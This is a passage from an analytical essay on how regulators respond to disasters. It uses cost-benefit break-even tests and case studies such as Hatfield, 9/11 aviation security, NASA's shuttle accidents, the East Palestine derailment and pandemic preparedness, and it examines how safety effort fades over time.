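The estimated rate nearly doubles, from 1.0 to 1.9 in 10,000. But regulators might have started with the same estimate and had much more or much less evidence for it:

| Evidence before the accident is equivalent to | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 accidents in 100,000 reactor-years | 1.0 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 1 accident in 10,000 reactor-years | 1.0 in 10,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 |
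| 0.1 accidents in 1,000 reactor-years | 1.0 in 10,000 | 7.3 in 10,000 |

A tenth of an accident represents a weak prior, such as an engineer's calculation based on little operating experience. Regulators of a new industry should therefore revise their risk estimates much more after a first accident than regulators of an old industry.

The American pumps would have to prevent about one accident in 11 to be worth their cost using the final estimate in the table's first row, but only about one in 70 using the final estimate in the last row. For Germany's closures, the break-even accident rate is one in 670 reactor-years, or about 15 in 10,000. For Japan's idle fleet, it is about 29 in 10,000, based on the extra fuel bill and the government's estimate of what Fukushima cost. Both rates are well above every estimate in the table.

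The calculation treats all reactors as alike, but investigators usually learn what caused an accident, so the estimate should rise more for plants with the same weakness and less for plants without it. This strengthens the case for checking Japan's other reactors, which had the same regulator as Fukushima.

### Probability neglect

Public demand for a mandate may hardly depend on p at all. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that people in the grip of strong emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

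| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Sunstein then asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some were given a risk of 1 in a million and others 1 in 100,000. With a plain description of the cancer, the tenfold higher risk raised the average offer by 173%, from about $71 to $194. With a gruesome description, it raised the average offer by only 81%, from about $133 to $241. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so this experiment is much weaker evidence than the one with shocks. The payments in both experiments were hypothetical.

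Probability neglect differs from the availability heuristic, though the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The availability heuristic makes people overestimate the probability of a disaster, while someone who neglects probability may know it is tiny and demand action anyway. Better statistics could correct the overestimate but might not change the demand for action.

The same habit can make people do too little. Sunstein describes research in which people treated risks below some threshold as zero and paid far more than the expected loss to insure against risks above it. In one study, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, the chance is about 1 in 80. A disaster can push a risk over the threshold, so people who had ignored it may soon demand its elimination. Sunstein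 adds in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that vivid reminders of real disasters can get people to take precautions they had neglected.

Sometimes officials overreact on purpose. Maor's example is the central banks that promised to do whatever was necessary in the financial crisis, putting effectiveness ahead of cost. Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the banking system in 2008 and later reduced it to $475 billion. If an overwhelming promise stops a panic, it may well pass the break-even test, because the panic would have been very costly and the government may not have to spend all the money. This reasoning does not carry over easily to engineering, because a promise of unlimited funds does not fix a mechanical fault.

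### Does a disaster prove that regulation failed?

After a disaster, people tend to think that officials should have seen it coming. *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) calls this feeling "policy regret" and says it tends to come with an impulse to make major reforms. It implies that the regulatory process had systematically blocked rules that would have been worth their cost.

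Coglianese and Carrigan (2012), in *Oversight in Hindsight*, question whether a disaster shows that the rules failed. According to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013), they argue that only a ban can eliminate a risk. A public that wants oil has to accept some chance of a spill, and regulators try to keep that chance low without stopping the drilling. A disaster can therefore happen even when the rules are working as intended. If a regulator sensibly accepts a yearly disaster risk of 1 in 1,000 at each of 50 plants, the chance of at least one disaster over 20 years is about 63%.

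Critics also worry that legislators acting in a hurry will blame regulation before they have the facts, revive pet projects that had lacked support, and attribute the disaster to too little government or too much, depending on their ideology. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Blame Game* describes how members of Congress attacked the FDA after a Massachusetts pharmacy's contaminated steroids caused hundreds of cases of meningitis, while the agency was still dealing with the outbreak.

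The main reply to the charge of overreaction is that the old rules were often too weak, so a sudden tightening may be a correction that should have come years earlier. *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) uses official inquiries to examine five disasters. New Zealand had two mining inspectors for the whole country when an explosion killed 29 men at the Pike River coal mine in 2010. Before Deepwater Horizon, the American offshore regulator had tried more than once to introduce reforms, including a "safety case", which requires a company to show that it can control the hazards of its operation. Industry, Congress and the White House budget office kept blocking them. Steinzor, a law professor, argues that rare inspections and low penalties encourage companies to put off safety spending and risk being caught.

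Black's cases show that some disasters follow serious regulatory failures, but not how often, because she chose disasters that regulatory failure had helped to cause. Investigators also look hardest for faults where something has gone wrong, and might find similar ones at agencies whose industries have been luckier. The two sides are closer on Deepwater Horizon than they first appear because, according to The Regulatory Review, Carrigan accepts that the regulator's shortcomings contributed to the blowout. Unlike Black, he doubts that the agency's revenue work caused those shortcomings.

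The break-even test can help if it is applied using the estimates available the day before the disaster. If a mandate would have passed the test then, adopting it afterwards is a late correction, even if the disaster revealed nothing new. If it would have failed, its supporters need to show that the disaster raised the estimate of p or L enough to change the result. If they cannot, the mandate is an overreaction.

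### Hatfield: speed limits and neglected track

On October 17, 2000, a cracked rail broke under an express train near Hatfield, north of London, and the derailment killed four people. *Remembering Hatfield*, from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, notes that Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, had scheduled the rail's replacement for some months later. Railway Gazette reported that Railtrack imposed 81 emergency speed restrictions two days after the crash. Railway 200's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* puts the eventual number at nearly 2,000 and calls the response disproportionate. The head of the Strategic Rail Authority called it "a collective nervous breakdown".

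No new law required the restrictions, but Railtrack was under political pressure. Train crashes at Southall in 1997 and Paddington in 1999 had killed 38 people, and Passenger Transport says the deputy prime minister was demanding a safe railway at any cost. Some journeys took four times as long, and Railtrack had to pay train operators £1 billion for the disruption. These payments were transfers between companies, so they are only a rough guide to what the delays cost passengers. But if the true cost was £1 billion, and a derailment ten times as deadly as Hatfield would do £200 million of harm, the restrictions would have had to prevent five such derailments to justify their cost.

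They also created new dangers. BBC News reported at the time that passenger numbers had fallen by almost half, and that the accident rate per kilometre was 12 times higher on the roads. Safety experts quoted by *The Economist* expected the extra traffic to cause five deaths and 75 serious injuries. Train drivers had to consult up to 16 pages of special instructions, which made them more likely to miss a red signal. That mistake was ten times as likely as a broken rail to cause a fatal accident, and it had caused the Paddington crash.

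Slowing trains for the first few days was reasonable, because Railtrack did not know how many other rails had similar cracks. It should have known, but its contractors had most of the knowledge about the track's condition. The longer the blanket restrictions lasted, the more they looked like an overreaction, since inspectors could have found the worst rails and let trains run normally elsewhere.

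The repairs are easier to defend. Smith (2004) writes in *Are Britain's railways costing too much?* that Hatfield led to a reappraisal of how much maintenance and renewal the network needed, and that costs rose sharply. Railtrack had already known that the Hatfield rail needed replacing, so at least part of this spending was overdue. BBC News reports that faulty points derailed a train at Potters Bar in May 2002, killing seven people, which suggests that the track had problems other than cracked rails. But none of this shows that the whole increase was justified.

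### Aviation security after September 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001, killed almost 3,000 people. Congress responded by making airport screening a federal job and requiring the screening of all checked bags. The government also ordered stronger cockpit doors and put many more armed marshals on flights.

After the September 11 attacks, many travellers drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the following year with those in earlier years and estimated that about 1,500 Americans died because they avoided flying, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew on the four hijacked planes. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2009) put the total as high as 2,300. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) questioned this explanation. They found that fatal accidents had risen mainly in the Northeast, near most of the destruction,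 and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. The number of deaths caused by avoiding planes is therefore uncertain.

These deaths came from fear rather than from the new rules, but they affect the case for the rules. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) points out that terrorists can produce fear far out of proportion to the expected harm. If visible security persuades frightened people to fly again, it can save lives even if it stops no attackers. But inconvenient security can cause deaths by leading people to drive instead. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) compared airports that introduced baggage screening at different times and found that screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6%. They calculated that the resulting switch to driving probably caused more than 100 road deaths.

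The measures differed greatly in value for money. In 2008 the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost $40 million a year and air marshals $900 million. If another attack on the scale of September 11 would do $200 billion of harm, the doors justify their cost by preventing an average of one such attack every 5,000 years, while the marshals have to prevent one about every 220 years.

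The locked cockpit doors pass this test easily, because the hijackers had needed to get into the cockpits. Stewart and Mueller judged, without measuring it, that air marshals were about a tenth as effective as the doors. Passengers had also changed their behaviour, at no cost to the government. Those on the fourth plane fought back once they heard what had happened to the others, and future hijackers could expect the same. Marshals can reduce only the risk that remains after locked doors and passengers who fight back, and that remaining risk may never have been as high as 0.45% a year.

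## How safety effort declines as memory fades

A mandate that was worth its cost when it passed can protect people less each year without anyone changing the law. This erosion is the gradual loss of spending, staff, enforcement or attention after a disaster. It differs from a rollback, which formally repeals or weakens the mandate. Researchers have measured erosion in a few areas where people's decisions can be counted, such as insurance purchases, clinical trials and spacecraft inspections.

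### Flood insurance returns to normal

American home insurance excludes flood damage, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy separate cover through a federal programme. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used 18 years of records to track how purchases changed after 643 major floods. Premiums do not go up when a community floods, so price cannot explain the changes. Given a community's geography, whether it floods in a particular year is also close to random.

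The number of flood insurance policies per resident jumped after a flood, peaked about 9% above its usual level and then fell steadily. Nine years after the flood, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. If another flood came, the same thing happened.

Most American communities have decades of flood records, so one more flood adds little information about the long-run risk. Gallagher simulated homeowners who took the whole 50-year record into account, and their flood insurance purchases did not match the real ones. Television coverage seems to affect purchases. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, purchases rose a third as much as in the flooded community, whether or not the two places had similar flood histories.

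Some of the decline may come from people moving rather than forgetting, if new residents consider only the floods since they arrived. Gallagher could not tell which policies lapsed because a house had changed owners, but insurance purchases returned to normal faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones. Dropping insurance was not always a mistake, since most premiums are 30–40% higher than the expected damage. But researchers usually think too few people are insured. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties have no flood insurance.

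### Quiet years and departing staff

Companies have a similar problem, because a safety programme that works produces years without a disaster. Suppose an inspection programme costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 4% to 1%. A manager who keeps the programme has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a disaster, and one who cancels it still has a 44% chance. The manager who cancels it may well retire having saved $100 million with no harm done, while the one who keeps it cannot point to any accident that the money prevented.

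People who remember the last disaster also leave. If 8% of an organisation's staff go each year, only about a quarter of the original staff remain after 17 years. Their replacements can read the accident report, but they may not know which of their many inherited procedures came out of it. They can also see what a procedure costs more easily than why it exists.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) found a similar decline among drug companies. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* studied firms that introduced drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of the 146 firms, 33% had a serious drug error in that period, according to Polidoro's *Never Again… Until Next Time*. Afterwards these firms applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles on new clinical trials. These effects weakened over time, according to *After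 catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review. Polidoro argues that firms swing between safety and innovation because the two compete for their attention. He considers complacency the most common cause of forgetting, but also mentions staff turnover, reorganisations and new executives.

Patents and trials measure attention only indirectly, though. A firm might run more trials after an error because the FDA demanded them, and fewer later because those trials had answered the question. More recent work has been mostly theoretical. *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (Broekema, 2025) sets out concepts for studying how organisations forget after a crisis but offers no new data.

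### Drift toward the limit

Effort can also decline while everyone still remembers the disaster. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the company fails financially, the staff have more work than they will accept, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency, which moves practice away from financial failure, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. Both pressures move practice toward the safety boundary.

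Workers constantly try small variations on a procedure and keep those that save time or money. Safety campaigns counter this, but the pressure for efficiency is permanent, so a campaign that ends after a few years only delays the drift toward unsafe practice. Workers also don't know exactly where the limit of safe operation is. They may cross what they think is the limit several times without harm, because there is usually some margin for error beyond it.

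Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing 193 people. Different people had decided on the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbours and timetable. Each was trying to save time or money in one part of the business, and none could easily see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thinks Bhopal and Chernobyl followed a similar course.

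The model explains why drift is likely but not how fast it happens or how often it ends in disaster. Rasmussen's examples come from accident inquiries, which don't cover companies whose practice drifted and then recovered without an accident.

### How small deviations become normal

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to these seals after earlier flights, and some had warned against launching in the cold expected that day.

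The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, described schedule pressure and a flawed launch decision. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan investigated the accident for years and decided that it had resulted from "mistake, not misconduct". She attributed it to the "normalization of deviance", in which departures from a rule gradually become an organisation's ordinary practice.

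Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* describes how NASA came to accept O-ring damage. When engineers first found a damaged O-ring, they ran tests and thought they understood the cause. The next flights went well, but then the damage returned. A second O-ring behind the first had held each time, so NASA waived its requirement and accepted minor erosion. Even the worst erosion it had seen did not cause a failure, and managers kept accepting more.

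A few safe returns were weak evidence that the shuttle could fly safely with a damaged seal, though each one looked like a successful test. If a damaged seal had a one in ten chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, ten flights in a row would still go well about 35% of the time. The original design standard was better evidence, because the O-rings were not supposed to erode at all.

Unlike Rasmussen's account, Vaughan's does not require anyone to cut corners. NASA's engineers investigated the damage and recorded their reasons for accepting it. In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that many shuttle parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so neither the O-ring damage nor the falling foam that later destroyed Columbia stood out as a sign of danger.

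### Lobbying after the public stops watching

Once public attention fades, organised firms regain the advantage over unorganised customers that Mancur Olson described, because firms still pay for the rule long after their customers have stopped thinking about it.

A firm may not need a repeal to weaken a safety rule. It can ask for a waiver, a later deadline, a narrower definition or a smaller inspection budget, none of which is likely to draw much press coverage. The waivers from the offshore Well Control Rule are one example. Such lobbying is hard to measure, and a weaker rule doesn't prove it took place. The chemical accident rule, for instance, has followed changes of president more closely than fading memories of any disaster.

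Firms also lobby hardest against costs they have not yet paid, such as new equipment, and costs that recur every year, because they have the most to gain from avoiding them.

### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

The fullest record of this decline comes from the investigation of the second shuttle accident. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) examined what had happened to NASA's safety effort in the 17 years since Challenger.

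After Challenger, NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster and fly again, and a White House committee put the cost of the recovery at $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. NASA moved control of the shuttle programme to its Washington headquarters because managers at its field centres had failed to pass on warnings. It also set up a safety office at headquarters, but did not give it the direct authority over safety work that the Rogers Commission had recommended.

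Early in 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set out to cut the shuttle budget by 3 to 5% a year. The Board says this was a reaction to a perception that the agency had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and built a bloated safety programme. The cuts went on for most of the decade, as figures from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board show:

| | Earlier | 2002 | Change |
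|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle workforce, including contractors | 30,091 (1993) | 17,462 | −42% |
| NASA's own shuttle staff | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 | −55% |
| Shuttle staff at NASA headquarters | 120 (1993) | 12 | −90% |
| Government inspection points at the Marshall centre | 49,000 (1990) | 13,700 | −72% |
| Contractor inspections at the Marshall centre | 821,000 (1990) | 461,000 | −44% |

In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less NASA oversight. NASA's safety advisory panel replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". A senior engineer, José Garcia, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was removing the system in which government and contractor teams checked each other's work. In 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation, including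 many inspections, to a private contractor. It also moved control of the programme back to its Houston centre. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, argued that the move would restore the flawed structure from before Challenger, and resigned when NASA went ahead.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that by 2003 several of the old problems had returned, including schedule pressure, too little concern about unexpected behaviour and a safety organisation that failed to speak up. It also found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without adequate analysis.

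Forgetting cannot fully explain the cuts, which began only five years after the Challenger accident and over the objections of people who remembered it well, such as O'Connor and Garcia. The Board also blamed the end of the Cold War, which had removed the main political reason for human space flight, and the rising cost of the International Space Station. From 1994 the White House budget office made NASA pay for the station's overruns out of its human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. The shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, compared with 13% for NASA's budget as a whole.

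Organised interests influenced where NASA made cuts. Its leaders tried to close a field centre or move its work elsewhere, but the centres, their contractors and their members of Congress resisted, so the shuttle workforce was easier to cut.

The shuttle's record probably made the cuts easier to defend. It flew 87 missions safely between the two accidents, and in September 2001 a NASA official testified that the agency had reduced the risk by more than a factor of five. But in 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had put the shuttle's reliability between 97 and 99%. The chance of 87 safe flights in a row is about 17% at 98% reliability and about 42% at 99%, so the successes did not rule out the risk the office had warned about. Columbia was lost on the next flight, bringing the loss rate to two in 113 flights, or 1.8%.

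NASA noticed some of the damage before the accident. By early 2000, internal and outside studies had convinced its leaders that the staff cuts had gone too far, so they stopped the downsizing and started hiring.

### When spending less is an improvement

Safety spending can fall without making anything less safe. A sensor may replace ten inspectors, or experience may show that a test never finds anything. A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that NASA had made its first round of shuttle cuts mainly by organising work better, without significantly affecting the programme's capabilities. The Columbia investigators thought some of the remaining inspections were redundant, but found that important ones were missing. They did not think the shortcomings in inspection had caused the accident.

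NASA was also flying less. According to the Board's figures, it made 37 flights in fiscal years 1993–97 and 23 in 1998–2002, a fall of 38%. The average shuttle workforce fell by 29% between the same periods, so the number of workers per flight rose. That ratio makes NASA's staffing look better than it was, because much of the work does not depend on the number of flights and the ageing shuttles needed more maintenance. But it shows that a total budget or headcount can mislead when the number of flights also changes.

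It would be better to measure results, such as how many faults inspectors find, but these figures can also be misleading. Between October 2000 and March 2003, inspectors recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 shuttle inspections where they could have rejected the work. The Board found that managers at the Kennedy centre discouraged inspectors from rejecting work and told them to settle problems informally with the contractor. A low fault rate is good news only if inspectors are free to report faults. One way to check is to have outsiders repeat a sample of the inspections, and another is to plant a few known faults and count how many the inspectors catch.

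### Higgs's ratchet

In his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economist Robert Higgs argued almost the opposite, that governments take on new powers in a crisis and give up only some of them afterwards, so they enter the next crisis with more power than they had before the last one. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the Second World War, and they still do. Higgs thought such powers last because new agencies and the people who benefit from those agencies defend them, courts treat them as precedents, and the public gets used to them.

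Higgs was mainly interested in government authority, while the evidence of erosion concerns how much effort people put in. Effort can decline in an agency that never shrinks back to its original size. Suppose a regulator has 100 inspectors before a disaster, 300 soon afterwards and 150 twenty years later. It would still have more inspectors than before the disaster, as Higgs would point out, even though it had lost half of them since the peak.

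The disasters in the earlier sections mostly fit this combination. Congress never repealed the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 or the chemical safety laws of 1986 and 1990. The basic rules on blowout preventers survived the revisions of 2019, while staffing at the offshore regulators fell by about a third between the Biden administration and 2026. The rewrite of American nuclear rules that began in 2025 is a stronger challenge to Higgs, because it changes the requirements themselves more than four decades after Three Mile Island.

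The ratchet also does not separate good measures from bad ones. A useless form can survive for decades because nobody has a strong reason to abolish it, while a valuable inspection programme loses its funding.

### What makes a measure last

Gallagher suggests selling flood insurance for several years at a time, or renewing it automatically, so that purchases stay at the level they reach after a flood. At present a homeowner loses her cover unless she acts to renew it. Many of the safety measures that faded also depended on somebody choosing them again every year, while many of those that lasted stayed in place without anyone having to act.

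Premarket approval is the best example of a safety rule that holds up as memory fades. Since 1962, companies have needed the FDA's approval before they can sell a new drug in the United States. If the FDA loses staff, companies wait longer and complain, as they did before the review fees of 1992, whereas companies have no reason to complain when an inspection agency loses staff and visits them less often. An approval rule can still weaken if the regulator starts to accept less evidence, but somebody has to decide to do that, and outsiders can usually see the change.

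A regulator funded by dedicated fees does not have to compete with schools and roads for money. But the fees give the companies that pay them a say in what the regulator does. Drug companies, for example, got review deadlines in return for theirs. Fees also do not protect a regulator completely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates but is still losing senior staff.

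A safety measure also lasts longer if a powerful group benefits from it. Established drug makers benefit when an approval rule keeps out cheaper, untested competitors, and the chemical industry's trade association lobbied to save the Chemical Safety Board because its members use the board's reports. The public benefits from inspections too, but few people organise to defend them.

Once a company has installed equipment, repealing the rule saves it only the upkeep. That helps to explain why double hulls on tankers, locked cockpit doors and rebuilt nuclear control rooms have outlasted the attention that led to them. A double hull still gives some protection if its owner loses interest in safety, but equipment that needs regular maintenance is less dependable, as the idle safety systems at Bhopal showed.

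Peer inspection can last when an accident at one firm would hurt all the others, as it has in the nuclear industry through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's trouble at the Peach Bottom plant suggests that such a system also needs a regulator that can close a plant.

Inspections paid for from a general budget have none of these protections. Legislators and managers have to approve the money again each year, other programmes compete for it, and the harm from cutting it may not appear until they have left. The Columbia investigators had no confidence in the shuttle's safety beyond a few years if it rested "solely on renewed post-accident vigilance", Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. They recommended an independent engineering authority to control all technical requirements and waivers, so that the shuttle programme could no longer relax a limit on its own, as it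 had with the O-rings.

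## Disasters that changed nothing, and precautions that came first

The six disasters from Elixir Sulfanilamide to Fukushima are well known partly because costly rules followed them. Studying only such cases is called selecting on the outcome, and it can make an ordinary feature of disasters look like a cause of the rules. Suppose somebody had drafted a proposal before 54 of 60 disasters, and costly rules followed six disasters, all among those 54. Someone who studied only those six would find a ready proposal every time and might conclude that it mattered, although only 11% of ready proposals became rules. The six disasters without a proposal would be too few to show whether having one helped.

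The six cases are still useful for comparing how rules arose and what became of them. The table treats Fukushima separately for each country:

| Disaster | Existing proposal? | Time to the main rule | Who mainly paid | Fit between cause and remedy | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | A drug bill, but not its new-drug section | 8 months | Firms with new drugs | Close | In force, and stricter since 1962 |
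| Thalidomide, 1961 | Yes, in a bill about prices | 11 months | Patients, through fewer and later drugs | Close for approval and trials, loose for effectiveness | The core, with less waiting and less proof |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No package, though engineers knew of the fault | 20 months | Electricity customers | Close | Most of it, until the rewrite ordered in 2025 |
| Bhopal, 1984 | No detailed safety rule | 22 months for disclosure, 7 to 11 years for plant safety | Chemical companies | Close for plant safety, loose for disclosure | The basic rules, but not later additions |
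| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Yes, a voluntary industry standard | 6 months for safety management, 6 years for well control | Offshore companies and idle workers | Close for management, partial for equipment | Most rules, with a smaller regulator |
| Fukushima, 2011: Japan | No | About 2 years | Electricity customers | Close for the new standards, loose for idling every reactor | The standards, while reactors restart |
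| Fukushima: Germany | Yes, an earlier phase-out | Under 5 months | Electricity customers, taxpayers and people breathing coal smoke | Poor | The closures |
| Fukushima: United States | Partly, in measures from after 2001 | 12 months | Utilities and their customers | Close | The equipment, with weaker flood protection |

Collections of other disasters tend to have the same bias. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that activists used to argue for controls on a technology, and most of its entries end with a new policy. Its compilers say they did not read all their sources closely. The page also links mad cow disease to the rise in European opposition to genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. A disaster can therefore bring costly rules to an industry that did not cause it.

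### East Palestine

On February 3, 2023, a wheel bearing overheated and failed on a Norfolk Southern freight train in East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 tank cars of hazardous materials, and spilled liquids caught fire. Three days later, the local incident commander had crews release and burn the vinyl chloride in five cars, which sent a mushroom-shaped cloud over the town. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the burn was unnecessary, and its *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) says that the commander had relied on incomplete and misleading information from the railroad and its contractors.

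The East Palestine derailment was sudden, happened in one place and got heavy television coverage, so it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Ohio's senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican J. D. Vance, soon introduced the Railway Safety Act. President Biden supported it, and a Senate committee approved it 16 to 11 in May 2023, according to APTA's *S. 576, the “Railway Safety Act of 2023”* (2024). But the full Senate never voted on it. News 5 Cleveland's *3 years after East Palestine Congress looks to take another shot* (2026) reports that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, did not think enough Republicans would support it.

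The bill was cheap compared with many of the rules in the table. CBO's *S. 576, Railway Safety Act of 2023* (2024), an estimate by Congress's budget office, put the total cost to private companies below $198 million a year. The main items were:

- **Detectors.** Railroads would have to install sensors along the track that notice overheated bearings. CBO expected this to cost tens of millions of dollars a year in rural areas, though railroads already had thousands of them and planned hundreds more.
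- **Tank cars.** Older cars would have to stop carrying flammable materials by the end of 2027 instead of May 2029, at a cost of tens of millions a year until then.
- **Spills.** Carriers would reimburse local communities for emergency work, at $15–20 million a year for about 80 incidents.
- **Crews.** Certain railroads would need at least two people on each freight train, which CBO thought would cost little.

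The railroads claim that the bill would cost billions. The crew requirement may be one reason for the gap. Two-person crews are already normal on the major railroads, as PBS notes, so the requirement would cost little now but would stop companies from saving money later by running trains with one person. Much of the cost also depends on rules that the Transportation Department would still have to write.

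Even at CBO's lower figure, it is unclear whether the bill was worth passing. Norfolk Southern agreed to pay more than $500 million over the derailment. If the full damage was $2 billion, a mandate costing $198 million a year would have to prevent one such derailment about every ten years to break even. It could prevent fewer and still be worthwhile if its true cost was well below that ceiling, or if it also prevented a worse accident in a city.

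Only part of the bill addressed what went wrong in the accident. The NTSB blamed the crew's late warning on the spacing of the detectors, among other things. It also blamed the continued use of an old type of tank car, because three of these cars broke open and fed the fire. The bill dealt with both problems, but its two-person crew requirement would have made no difference because the train already had three people aboard.

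Regulators and states did more than Congress. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration required two-person crews on most freight trains, after abandoning a similar proposal in 2019. By then eleven states had their own crew requirements, according to Route Fifty's *Biden administration mandates two-person crews on freight trains* (2024). Another federal rule made even the smallest railroads plan how to tell firefighters quickly what a train was carrying, though according to Fortune (2024) it was unclear whether the rule would have changed the outcome in East Palestine. Federal oversight also showed signs of weakening. The government disbanded its rail safety advisory committee in August 2025. When it announced the committee's return in January 2026, unions complained that the committee would have half as many members as before (WVXU's *Rep. Emilia Sykes introduces new railway safety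 bill* (2026)).

Senators introduced the bill again in February 2026. One of them, Jon Husted of Ohio, said opponents had been "dragging their feet trying to run out the clock", the tactic Birkland describes. In May President Trump endorsed the bill while seeking union support for the midterm elections, and a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add it to a large highway bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). The railroads replied that several of the mandates had nothing to do with the causes of the East Palestine derailment, and that 2025 had been their safest year ever by several measures (FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*).

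The highway bill then stalled. In July the Transportation Secretary asked Congress to attach the rail provisions to a temporary extension of the existing highway law if necessary. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) reported in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* that the chair of one Senate committee involved said she was leaning against it. In September Congress extended existing transport policy until December 11, according to Jeans-Gail (2026) in *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*. Less than two weeks before that deadline, the House had still not voted on the highway bill, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* predicted another extension into 2027. Bills that have not passed expire when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to start again.

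In 2023 the rail bill drew plenty of public attention, but too few Republican senators supported it. It made the most progress in the House more than three years after the derailment, when the president wanted union votes.

### Pandemic preparedness after Covid-19

Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet Congress spent little on preventing the next pandemic. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a programme of about $65 billion over seven to ten years for faster vaccines, better tests, protective equipment and early warning. Congress never provided anything close to that. In December 2022 it passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, a much smaller commitment that set up a White House preparedness office and reorganised some responsibilities.

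The plan would have cost $6.5 billion a year for ten years. If a pandemic like Covid-19 happens once every 50 years and costs the United States $10 trillion, the average loss is $200 billion a year. The plan would then break even if it reduced that loss by about 3%, either by stopping outbreaks or by getting vaccines to people sooner. These assumptions are rough, but even if the average loss were a fifth as large, the plan would need to reduce it by only about 16%.

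The government did spend money on the pandemic itself, paying trillions of dollars in relief and helping to develop vaccines in less than a year. Birkland found the same pattern with hurricanes. People who need relief can ask for it, but nobody knows whom a better early warning system will save. Many voters were also tired of the subject by 2022, and the parties had spent two years fighting over masks, closures and vaccine requirements.

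Prevention was harder to agree on because it was uncertain whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory, which would call for tighter control of research, or spread from animals, which would call for monitoring farms and markets. AI Impacts found no significant policy changes on risky virus research by the end of 2023. In May 2025 Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for some experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. That came more than five years after the outbreak, outside the two-year period in which Birkland looks for a disaster's effects.

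International efforts were also slow. In December 2021 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and adopted one in May 2025. The treaty gives WHO no power to enforce it, and the United States is not taking part. The members also put off negotiating the details of how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. A new fund at the World Bank raised about $2 billion in its first two years.

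### Why Chernobyl led to treaties

Three Mile Island cost American utilities a great deal but did not lead to a treaty. Almost no radiation reached other countries, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could correct the faults at home. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, reviewed its voluntary safety standards. In 1982 it began sending experts to inspect plants, but only when the host government asked.

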